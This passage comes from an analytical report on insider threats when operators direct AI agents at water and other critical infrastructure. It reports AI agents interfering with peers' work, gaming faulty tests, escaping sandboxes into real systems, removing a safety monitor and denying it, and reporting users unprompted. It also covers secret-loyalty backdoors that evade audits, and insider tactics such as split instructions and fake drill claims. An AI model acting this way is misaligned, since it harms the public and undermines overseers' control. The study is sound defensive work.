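Boden, Gallo and most of the other industrial insiders described earlier knew their equipment well. An operator who directs agents in plain English may know much less about how the equipment behind the SCADA screen works. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports that the expertise OT requires has often discouraged hackers, and that security specialists see AI lowering this barrier.

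*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by the US consultancy Booz Allen of how far AI can supply the missing knowledge. The company set leading AI models against an isolated replica of a factory's control system, with hundreds of devices, and told them only the boundaries of its networks. The models met all eight objectives, the last of which was to take control of a robotic arm and move it. In one run, a model got from the outer perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. The test's rules required them to pause for a person's consent before anything physical happened. Similar work used to take several specialists days.

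Booz Allen sells cyber security services, and a laboratory has no night staff who might notice something odd. The tests also simulated an outsider, so the 16 minutes measure how long a model needed to reach roughly the position in which the example utility's supervising operator starts every shift. The more relevant result for an insider is that the models worked out unfamiliar equipment without documents or guidance.

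Models differ widely in their ability to plan attacks on industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans. Three succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered leading models succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%, and the best US open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, and it tested only planning. Even if an infrastructure owner chose a weaker model for its agents, an insider could still consult a stronger one at home.

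Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In May 2026, the industrial security firm Dragos reported an intrusion into the networks of several Mexican government organisations, according to Pogorelec. The attacker used commercial AI models, mostly Claude, which identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible way into OT. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. It concluded that AI had reduced the time and skill needed to find the target but had introduced no new techniques.

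### Speed and reach

The reach of an instruction is the set of equipment, accounts or agents that it can affect before anyone else must act. At the example utility, that can be all 300 stations. If an operator working by hand needs two minutes to change the target at one station, changing every station would take ten hours, which is longer than most shifts and gives colleagues time to ask questions. If 40 agents work in parallel, each changing seven or eight stations at 30 seconds per change, they finish in about four minutes.

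A conventional control system may also have a command that changes many stations at once, but engineers normally decide in advance which stations it covers. An orchestrating agent can assemble any group of stations that an operator describes in a sentence, including one that no engineer considered.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Faster defence against outsiders won't necessarily help against an insider. *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026) contrasts attacks that unfold in minutes with the 10 to 14 days a typical firm takes to install security patches. A supervising operator doesn't need an unpatched flaw, so even if the utility patched everything overnight, that person could do just as much.

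The changes take four minutes to issue, but the harm can take longer. Water stored in the system can delay the effect of a change by a day or more, as officials estimated at Oldsmar. A change that bursts a main or damages a pump does harm without that delay. The time available to respond therefore depends on the physical process as well as the agents, and an owner could estimate it separately for each kind of equipment.

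A standing instruction also reaches forward in time, into later shifts when a colleague is on duty and the insider is asleep.

### Deniability

A harmful request can hide inside a routine one. In the patching example mentioned earlier, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an update agent that can write to files across all of an organisation's devices. The insider asks it to apply a security patch everywhere and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. Those logs record the network connections that the firewall allowed or blocked, so an investigator would probably want them. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. Its own permissions allow this, even though the insider is not in the IT group with special privileges.

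Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a trusted program uses its authority for someone who lacks it. A check on the person making the request would have stopped the insider in the example, but it would not stop any of the 12 people at the example utility whose job is to give the agents instructions. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. That is sensible for logs because such requests are easy to recognise, but a harmful pressure change inside a repair request is much harder to single out because nearly every repair involves a pressure change.

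The wording also gives the insider a defence. "Clean up" could mean delete, compress or move to an archive, so the insider can say afterwards that the agent misunderstood. Giving the agent the same instruction again may not settle the matter for an investigator. The agencies point out that agents may act differently on identical prompts, because of randomness in the model or changes in the surrounding information.

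Agents could make some insiders easier to catch, though. Unlike Boden's radio commands, a typed instruction has wording that investigators can interpret, provided the owner keeps the text and each person has a separate login. A careful insider would choose wording with an innocent reading, but an angry or hurried one might not.

### Harm without a harmful instruction

An insider may be able to cause harm without writing anything harmful. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) considers an insider who controls only how an agent's possible actions are presented to it, for example in a menu. This insider adds an option that damages someone else's work, and the agent chooses it. Kanchi calls this "attribution laundering" because the log records the harm as the agent's own action. The insider can defend the longer menu as a way to improve performance. The access-control system also records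 no refusal, because the agent already had permission to take the action.

The experiments distinguish between what software permits an agent to do and what its owner has assigned to it. At the example utility, an agent might be able to change any of the 300 stations but be responsible for only eight. Kanchi counts an action as a "crossing" if the software permits it, it falls outside the agent's assignment and it changes something belonging to another agent. A fixed rule identified the crossings from logs designed to reveal tampering, so no model had to judge them.

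In the main experiment, two copies of the same model worked in a simulated system for releasing software. Each had to get its own release through a series of jobs by a deadline, using a shared pool of machines. Each could also cancel the other's jobs, although its written assignment covered only its own. An agent that made the best possible choices could finish on time without interfering with the other's jobs.

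Competitive scoring gave agents an incentive to interfere with each other, though nobody told them to. Each agent's reward was 50 + (own score − peer's score)/2. An agent heading for a score of 0 while its peer headed for 100 would earn 0. If it wrecked the peer's release and brought the peer's score down to 0 as well, it would earn 50.

Kanchi varied whether the reward was independent or competitive, whether the menu listed the action against the peer, and whether the text stated the action's payoff. Three models ran 52 episodes of each of the eight combinations. The table gives the number of episodes, out of 52, in which an agent crossed.

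| Reward | Action against the peer | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent or competitive | Unlisted, with payoff stated or unstated | 0 in every combination | 0 in every combination | 0 in every combination |
| Independent | Listed, payoff unstated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, payoff stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed, payoff unstated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
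| Competitive | Listed, payoff stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same tools and permissions in every episode, so they could always have cancelled a peer's job, but none did unless the menu listed that action. When the menu listed it and the reward was competitive, stating the payoff significantly increased crossings in all three models. Competition without a stated payoff had a statistically significant effect only on Sonnet 4.5.

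The zeros are slightly less reliable than they look. GLM-5 returned no text in 28 to 35% of its calls in two of the combinations where the action was unlisted. In an earlier test that simulated a queue of security incidents, it crossed once in ten episodes with the action unlisted. The menu clearly has a large effect, but an owner shouldn't assume that a short menu makes crossings impossible.

Kanchi tested eight models across the two simulations. Two newer ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never crossed in their 100 combined episodes. However, in 20 of those episodes the action was unlisted and a crossing was unlikely anyway, and Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test. Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each crossed in nine episodes out of ten in the version of the incident queue that listed the action and stated its effect. When the two newer models explained themselves, they mostly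 cited harm or unfairness to the other agent and less often the limits of their assignment, so they might be less reliable when an action is outside their assignment but looks harmless.

In a revised version of the incident queue, where both agents could meet their deadlines, two defences each stopped every action outside an agent's assignment. One was a fixed rule that refused such actions, and the other was a smaller model that reviewed each action before it took effect. Without them, Sonnet 4.5 acted outside its assignment in 27 of 40 episodes, DeepSeek in 24 and GLM-5 in 3. With either defence, the number of deadlines the other agent missed because of interference fell from 15 (Sonnet 4.5) and 14 (DeepSeek) to at most one. But neither defence caught agents that exaggerated the severity of their own incidents to take a shared slot. In a water system, the equivalent might be an agent that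 overstates how empty its own tank is and so draws supply away from the next district, without touching a station outside its assignment.

These simulations had only two agents, clear assignments and, in the conditions with the most crossings, a reward for doing better than a peer. Few water companies would score their pump agents against one another, so the result of 52 out of 52 does not predict what would happen at a real utility. The experiments also included no actual insider and no investigator. Kanchi showed that a menu can change what agents do, and inferred from this that people would blame the model.

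That reasoning is plausible because models sometimes exceed their bounds with no insider involved. Kanchi cites two disclosures from July 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude models had compromised three outside organisations during cyber security evaluations, after reaching real systems they had been told were out of bounds. OpenAI reported that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and accessed the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An insider who blames the AI after an incident can now point to these precedents. They ought also to help an operator whose agents really did malfunction, if the records are good enough to show which happened.

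### Rule-breaking that spreads

Agents that share a record of their work can also pick up rule-breaking from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments on this, with 20,111 agents and six leading commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code merely to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent that passed the faulty test was counted as cheating.

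Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. When agents could open a shared record that listed a teammate's cheat as "accepted", 94% of those that saw it cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and behavior varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

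Rejecting cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one.

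Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, the overall share of agents that cheated had reached 30% in networks where honest agents stayed silent and 12% in those where they posted warnings. The cheating did not last in these networks, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

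An insider at the example utility might exploit this by getting one agent to skip a required check before changing a pressure target. If the shared job history marked the job as complete, other agents might start skipping the check too. The log would then contain dozens of violations by agents the insider had never instructed, and investigators would have good reason to suspect a fault in the model.

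Nobody has shown that this would work with agents that run pumps. Vaid's agents wrote code, and they were given a test they could not pass honestly. An agent running pumps can usually do its job without breaking a rule, so it has less reason to copy a shortcut. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, which makes them less informative about ordinary teams but closer to deliberate sabotage.

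Agents also cheated without a planted example. In teams told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. An investigator who finds the same violation across many agents therefore can't assume that a person started it.

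## Whether the agents refuse harmful instructions

An insider who uses agents instead of human accomplices no longer risks a colleague refusing to help. How much protection this removes depends on how often colleagues refuse and whether agents would refuse in their place.

How often people refuse harmful orders depends on the circumstances, so they are an uneven standard for judging AI agents. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues described an experiment in which a caller posing as an unfamiliar doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the drug's label. Twenty-one started to comply before an observer stopped them. When Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977, they used a drug the nurses knew well and let them talk to colleagues, and only 2 of 18 complied. An AI agent may be as well informed about pumps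 as those nurses were about the drug, but it can often consult only the person who gave the order.

### How models rank instructions

Developers train their models to give some instructions priority over others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions explicitly. OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

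| Level | Where the instruction comes from | At the example utility |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's published rules, which nobody can override | Rules against breaking the law or physically harming people |
| System | OpenAI, through further rules or messages | Nothing the utility can write |
| Developer | The customer that builds on the model | The utility's standing instruction |
| User | The person who types | "Lower pressure in the eastern district from 1 to 5 a.m." |
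| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults, which context can override | How much detail a report contains |
| No authority | Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own messages | Sensor readings, or the text of a maintenance ticket |

If a maintenance ticket contains a line telling the agents to open every valve, they should ignore it because a ticket has no authority. If the supervising operator types the same line, they should obey unless a higher-ranking instruction forbids it. Ranking instructions by source therefore helps against outsiders who insert text into the system, but an insider already has the operator's authority.

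A message's rank also depends on the channel it arrives through. The software around the model labels each message as "developer" or "user", and the model has no way to verify the label. OpenAI acknowledges that a model reached through the programming interface cannot determine whether a separate end user exists. A supervising operator who is allowed to edit the standing instruction can therefore write with the utility's full authority.

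An instruction can gain authority when one agent passes it to another. The orchestrating agent's tasks probably reach the other agents as user or developer messages, since the agents need some authority to act on. Anthropic's rule has a similar effect, because it treats a Claude agent that directs other Claude agents as their operator or user. If the orchestrating agent accepts a bad instruction, the agents below it receive a binding order from their usual source.

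### How people and models respond to dishonest requests

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) directly compared people and AI models as subordinates, and also examined the people giving the orders. In the first study, 597 participants earned one US cent for each point reported across ten die rolls, so overstating a roll paid more. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

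About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among participants who had to write an explicit rule for each possible roll, to about 50% among those who chose example data to train the machine, and to about 15% among those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study let 801 participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. The researchers argue that a vague goal lets people get a dishonest result without spelling it out.

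This result matters more for ordinary staff than for a determined saboteur, who has already accepted doing wrong. A supervising operator under pressure to cut the electricity bill could tell the agents to minimise pumping costs and not ask how. If the agents then let the tanks run too low for firefighting, the operator, who never ordered that, could deny responsibility more easily than if the instruction had named stations and pressures.

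In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents, and 975 other people played the human agents. The human agents earned money for following their instructions. Almost all agents of both kinds complied when asked to be honest, but the AI agents complied far more often when asked to cheat fully, such as by reporting a six every time. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. The difference remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other, so it did not come from the wording.

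A fourth study replaced the dice with earned income and a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, compared with about 95% of full-cheating requests in the dice task. Human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40% of such requests across the two tasks. Köbis and colleagues suggest that tax evasion may prompt more caution because it breaks a well-known norm. Sabotaging a water supply breaks an even clearer norm, which is a reason to expect more refusals when the sabotage is obvious. A harmful pressure target may draw fewer refusals because, like a die roll, it is only a number.

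Developers released all four models in 2023 and 2024, so the percentages should not be applied to the models an infrastructure owner would buy today. Newer models do not necessarily refuse more, since GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and the easiest to correct with a warning. The models in Vaid's 2026 experiments differed widely in rule-breaking, but nobody asked them to cheat, so the experiments do not measure how a current model responds to a harmful request from an authorised person.

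Köbis and colleagues also tested three kinds of warning meant to reduce compliance: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting it. They placed each one either in the system-level message or at the end of the participant's own instruction. The flat ban at the end of the instruction worked best in both tasks, but some compliance usually remained even with task-specific bans. The utility could use fixed software to add such a ban to everything its supervising operators type. However, someone would first have to foresee the harmful act, and if they can, an engineered limit protects more reliably than a sentence the agent may disregard.

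### What developers now ask of their models

OpenAI's October 2026 revision organises the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and not just interpret specific instructions. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, within limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

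An agent that considers the purpose of an instruction should help catch a negligent operator's mistakes. If somebody types 25 bar instead of 2.5, the agent has a reason to ask. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a similar example from OpenAI's Model Spec, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. The agent can do this without suspecting anyone, because it only needs to notice that an action with serious consequences differs from the usual pattern.

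If an agent serves the intent of whoever is typing, understanding that intent better makes it more useful to a malicious operator. The ranking of instructions could prevent this, because OpenAI tells models to disregard an instruction that conflicts with the letter or the implied intent of a higher-ranking one. The utility could state in its standing instruction that the agents exist to keep safe water flowing and that no supervising operator may change this purpose. An order to drain the tanks would then conflict with the utility's intent, provided that supervising operators cannot edit the standing instruction.

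OpenAI does not want its models to overrule people whenever they disagree. According to Mowshowitz, a model should warn a person who is making a mistake but should not replace that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if the company trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. This argument is reasonable for a chatbot with a billion users but weaker for pump controls, where the range of acceptable outcomes is narrower and the owner can define most of them.

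Two details in the new version could help an insider. First, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, although he cites an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice because users could already authorise side effects. Second, under a root-level rule that he quotes, GPT should treat side effects as real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", so an insider could tell the agents that the changes are a drill on a simulator. The utility can guard against this by stating in the standing instruction that the agents' connections to the pumps are always live.

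OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the company had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and judgment than on rules, but it also lists a few things Claude should never do, whoever asks. These include helping to attack critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems or financial systems, and helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its military or its economy. Anthropic means these bans for flagrant cases, where Claude knows it is doing something forbidden or thinks it quite likely. In ordinary cases, Claude should generally follow an instruction from the company deploying it if there is plausibly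 a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. It should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows.

The constitution also covers lesser attempts to concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic's reasoning is close to the argument about accomplices, since it wants Claude to refuse to help with a power grab as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the power to account, and whether the action depends on concealment. The provision fits a telecoms manager who orders agents to cut mobile service in opposition districts on election day better than it fits a technician with a grudge, who is not concentrating power.

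Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues propose a different boundary in *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article. They argue that in high-stakes settings, especially government, developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it serves, but only within the limits of those laws. The law would also place duties directly on agents, without necessarily giving them rights.

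One advantage of law-following agents for infrastructure is that legislatures, rather than AI companies, would decide what the agents must refuse. US law already makes it a crime to tamper with a public water system, which Travnichek admitted doing in Kansas. But many crimes depend on intent. An operator may lawfully lower the pressure so that a crew can repair a main, but not to leave a hospital without water, even though the commands may be identical. A law-following agent would still have to find out why someone wants the change.

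### What the agent cannot see

The agents closest to the equipment have the most difficulty telling whether an instruction is harmful. The agent that changes station 88 for the night repair has no reason to refuse, because only the orchestrating agent has the operator's original instruction. An insider can also split a plan into several instructions given on different nights, each of which may be harmless by itself.

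OpenAI's 2025 version includes a partial remedy. A model should work within an agreed scope that covers its goals, acceptable side effects and when to stop, and any agents it delegates to must keep to the same scope. For the night repair, the scope might be 14 stations until 5 a.m., and an agent asked to change a fifteenth could decline without judging anybody's motives. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 version adds a warning against using delegation to get around restrictions. These rules help when an agent or a hurried operator strays from the plan, but a malicious supervising operator can ask for a scope of 300 stations.

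An agent also cannot easily check a cover story. A human colleague who is told that a pressure test is due and customers have been warned might phone the crew or remember that nobody mentioned a test. An agent could look for a matching work order, and this check is worth building in, but it only helps if the operator could not have written the work order too.

Agents that refuse too readily also cause harm. If a chemical entered one of the utility's reservoirs, the supervising operator might order the agents to cut off water to 40,000 homes immediately, but a saboteur could give the same order. OpenAI instructs a model to default to inaction when two root-level rules conflict. That is sensible for a purchase or an email, but here it would let contaminated water reach people's taps.

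Justified refusals would be rare, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the utility's supervising operators give 50 instructions a day, or 18,250 a year, and a seriously harmful one occurs once in ten years. If the agents refuse 90% of harmful instructions and wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate ones, they will make about 182 wrong refusals a year and 0.09 correct ones, so roughly one refusal in 2,000 is justified. Even if they wrongly refuse only one legitimate instruction in 1,000, only about one refusal in 200 is justified. Staff would soon assume that every refusal was a mistake.

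A malicious operator can also reword a refused request and try again. If each new wording had an independent 10% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). The attempts would not be independent, however. A model may consistently refuse the same kind of request, which lowers the chance of success, but the operator also learns from each refusal, which raises it. Unlike a human colleague, an agent that starts each session without a record of the last one would not remember earlier attempts and so could not tell anyone about them.

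Refusal is therefore most useful for blatantly harmful requests, and when it leads to a question or a second opinion instead of just blocking the work. Even 182 wrong refusals a year are tolerable if a colleague can clear each one in two minutes. Whether another AI model could give that second opinion depends on the rules for two-person approval.

### When somebody has altered the model

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the model. An insider who can influence its training, perhaps at the supplier that adapts it for the utility, could try to give it a secret loyalty, which means training it to covertly advance one person's interests while otherwise behaving normally. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors who saw only the model's input and output text could detect narrow loyalties of this kind in three sizes of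 an open model.

Five fixed techniques, including direct questioning, detected nothing when the auditor did not know whose interests the model served, even if the auditor knew what triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew who the person was, the techniques' detection rates ranged from 0 to 17% (five answers out of 30). Without knowing who the person was, an automated auditing agent also could not reliably distinguish the altered models from unaltered ones. Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor identified planted examples even when they made up a small share of the data, although its precision fell as the share shrank.

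The largest model had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so the rates may not apply to them. Still, a utility that tests its agents by typing harmful instructions and counting the refusals could easily miss a loyalty to one person. It should also ask its supplier who can change the training data and who checks it.

### Whether an agent should report its operator

At the example utility, an agent may be the only witness to what the supervising operator types at 3 a.m. If it refuses a harmful instruction and nobody hears about it, the insider has lost very little time. A human subordinate who refused to poison a reservoir would also be expected to tell someone. People who favour reporting by agents can also argue that agents are replacing the staff who might have reported the operator.

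Developers have been reluctant to let models report misconduct to outsiders without permission. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited models from acting as enforcers of law or morality and named whistleblowing as an example. OpenAI itself monitors how its models are used, and it may alert the police if human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Anthropic's constitution accepts that unauthorized reporting could be justified in principle if the misconduct is severe and other options are exhausted. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to rule it out, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for dealing with such reports.

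In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the press and law enforcement in tests that gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing, suitable tools and a standing instruction to take initiative. The wrongdoing in those tests was invented, and an insider at a real utility could invent some too, perhaps by typing threats from a colleague's unlocked computer so that the agent reports the colleague. The false account could then last a long time, as the mistaken account of the Oldsmar incident did even though people investigated it.

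Much of the disagreement concerns reports to outsiders. A report to the infrastructure owner is easier to defend, because the owner outranks the supervising operator and can ask for it in advance. If agents have a standing instruction to notify the security team of certain refusals, they are following instructions when they do so. This seems compatible with OpenAI's prohibition, which allows a model to consider such aims where they serve the chain of command. Mowshowitz reports that under the 2026 version, models should also flag evidence of compromised oversight. The notice should go to someone other than the operator on duty, and fixed software could send it so that it does not depend on the agent's judgment. It should include only what the operator typed and what the agent refused, and people should decide whether to accuse anyone.

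With perhaps 182 wrong refusals a year, most notices would concern innocent staff. The security team would need to treat a single notice as routine and look for repeated attempts or unusually dangerous requests. Staff should know that the notices exist, because this is fair and may deter some of them from making harmful requests. A coerced operator might also benefit, because they could credibly tell the criminal that the system had refused and alerted security. But a notice could also put the operator's family in greater danger, so it should not appear on a screen that the operator may have to show to someone else.

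An internal reporting channel fails if the insider receives the reports, or if management wants to conceal the harm. A utility could also send a regulator copies of reports in a few agreed categories, such as attempts to disable water-quality alarms. The regulator would then learn of the worst cases without an agent having to decide by itself whom to contact.

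## Vetting and monitoring the people who instruct the agents

Agents will probably refuse some harmful instructions and carry out others, so an infrastructure owner still depends on the people who instruct them. Personnel security means choosing those people and noticing when one becomes a risk. The employer first identifies the posts in which someone could do serious harm. It then checks candidates for those posts, keeps evaluating the people it appoints, helps any who get into difficulty, and removes each person's access when they leave.

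Employers have vetted and monitored staff for decades without learning much about how well it works. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, write that many established practices in personnel security have only limited evidence behind them. Like the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, they report that most known insiders turned against their employer after joining. They add that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. Both findings are based only on insiders who were caught, but they are still a reason to put at least as much effort into checking people after they are hired as before.

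### What three US regimes require

The Personnel Reliability Program dates from the Cold War and covers people who work with US nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a separate rule for civilian power plants, 10 CFR 73.56, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets a much lighter standard, *CIP-004-7*, for the power grid.

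| | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear plants | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Those with access to the weapons or control over them | Those who enter protected areas unescorted, or who could affect safety or security electronically | Those with electronic or unescorted physical access to the more important control systems |
| Checks before access | Background investigation, medical evaluation, interview | Identity, past employers, credit, references, full criminal record, psychological test | Identity and seven years of criminal records |
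| Repeat checks | Continuous evaluation, with a new investigation traditionally every five years | Criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for the most sensitive jobs | Criminal records every seven years |
| Observation at work | Supervisors, colleagues and medical staff report changes | Colleagues report concerns, and a supervisor reviews each person yearly | None required |
| Review of who has access | Officials certify each person | Managers re-approve the list for vital areas at least every 31 days | Quarterly check of authorisations; check of privileges every 15 months |

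The Defense Department has reissued its policy several times, and details such as the intervals vary between versions. The nuclear-plant entries follow the text in force in July 2026. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) explains that the federal energy regulator approved eleven revised standards in March 2026, which take effect on 1 April 2028. Version 7 of the grid standard applies until then. The revisions mainly help grid companies use virtual machines, and NERC's *CIP-004-8* keeps its predecessor's purpose of reducing the risk from individuals who access grid systems.

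The regimes differ most in what they require between formal checks. A nuclear-plant worker must promptly report an arrest, and a reviewing official must reconsider that person's access the same day. If an engineer covered by the grid standard is arrested a month after passing the criminal check, the standard does not require the employer to find out until the next check, almost seven years later.

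None of the three covers a water company, so the example utility would have to adopt one voluntarily. The full nuclear-plant programme would be expensive for a whole workforce but might be affordable for 12 people.

### Reach as the test of a sensitive post

All three regimes mostly decide which posts are sensitive by what a person can enter or log in to. That worked well when the person who gave a command also needed access to the equipment. In an agent system, the agents have that access, and an engineer who writes the agents' standing instructions in an office document may never log in to SCADA.

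Under the grid standard, whether the engineer needs vetting depends largely on how the owner classifies the agent system. The engineer probably needs vetting if the owner treats it as a control system of high or medium impact, but may have no access that the standard covers if the owner treats it as an office tool that sends requests to the control system. Owners will at least have an occasion to decide, because the revised standards will require them to identify and classify virtual machines and shared computing infrastructure, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026).

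The nuclear-plant rule comes closer, because it covers anyone whose duties allow them to "take actions by electronic means", on site or remotely, that could harm safety, security or emergency preparedness. Writing a standing instruction arguably counts as such an action. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a supplier's engineer who adapts the model before the plant receives it.

A nuclear rule, 10 CFR 11.11 (text on FindLaw), requires certain facilities to identify every job in which a person could steal nuclear material or commit dangerous sabotage, including by "directing or coercing any individual" to help. The rule was written in the 1980s with human subordinates in mind, but the same reasoning applies to someone who directs AI agents.

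An infrastructure owner could therefore define a sensitive post by how much its holder's instructions to the agents can affect. Suppose the example utility's 12 authorised people hold the following posts.

| Post | People | Has a SCADA login | Reach of one instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising operator on shifts | 8 | Yes | 300 stations |
| Engineer who writes standing instructions | 2 | No | 300 stations, on every shift until somebody changes the text |
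| Operations manager | 1 | No | 300 stations |
| Supplier's support engineer | 1 | No | 300 stations |

A test based on SCADA logins finds eight of the 12 sensitive posts, while one based on reach finds all 12 and also people outside them. An IT administrator who can edit the file containing the standing instruction, or reset a supervising operator's password, could reach all 300 stations without permission to instruct anything. So could somebody at the supplier who controls the model's training data. Martin and Mercer's observation that insiders tend to acquire extra access is a good reason to count the access a person could easily obtain as well as the access that comes with their post.

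Reach has two weaknesses as a test. First, it can change overnight. An engineer who connects the agents to a new tool may increase the reach of a dozen posts without the personnel department knowing. The 31-day list that nuclear plants keep would be a better model than a seven-year check, with an extra review whenever the agents' permissions change. Second, a count of stations is a crude measure of harm. One station that feeds a hospital may matter more than 50 that top up rural tanks, so the utility should also weigh the number of people served and how quickly the damage would occur.

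The utility can reasonably limit this test to people whose instructions the agents are supposed to follow. The test could be stretched to cover technicians, because they write maintenance tickets that agents read, and an agent that wrongly obeyed a ticket would give its author enormous reach. But vetting every technician for that reason would be excessive. The utility can instead treat obedience to a ticket as a fault in the agents.

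### What checks before hiring miss

The Akhter case shows that a background check can meet ordinary standards and still fail. Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access government computers without authorisation, among other crimes. Opexus, a contractor that supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies, hired them in 2023 and 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, Opexus had run seven-year background checks, and the convictions were just too old to appear. Anyone could have found the convictions by searching the brothers' names online.

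The grid standard uses the same seven-year window, whereas the nuclear-plant rule requires the reviewing official to consider the entire criminal record. Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years. A ten-year check would have found the Akhters' convictions when Opexus hired them, but it could miss them today.

Sohaib Akhter also told Bloomberg that Opexus hired him while security clearances he needed were still pending, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025). A nuclear plant, by contrast, may not grant access until the reviewing official has evaluated everything the rule requires. An infrastructure owner short of people who understand its agents will be tempted to hire them before their clearances come through, as Opexus apparently did.

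Background checks that went further back would still miss people who had no record when they joined. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects cases from nuclear facilities, armies, banks and bodyguard units to warn managers against relying on background checks. Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at a Russian nuclear facility in Podolsk when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed lie detector tests while he was spying for Moscow.

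Bunn and Sagan also describe how managers come to exempt people they like. In June 1984 the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi began receiving death threats. Her security staff prepared for an attack from outside. When officials proposed moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, she refused, because she did not want to be seen removing people from one community. Two of the guards, one of them a longtime favourite of hers, shot her dead that October.

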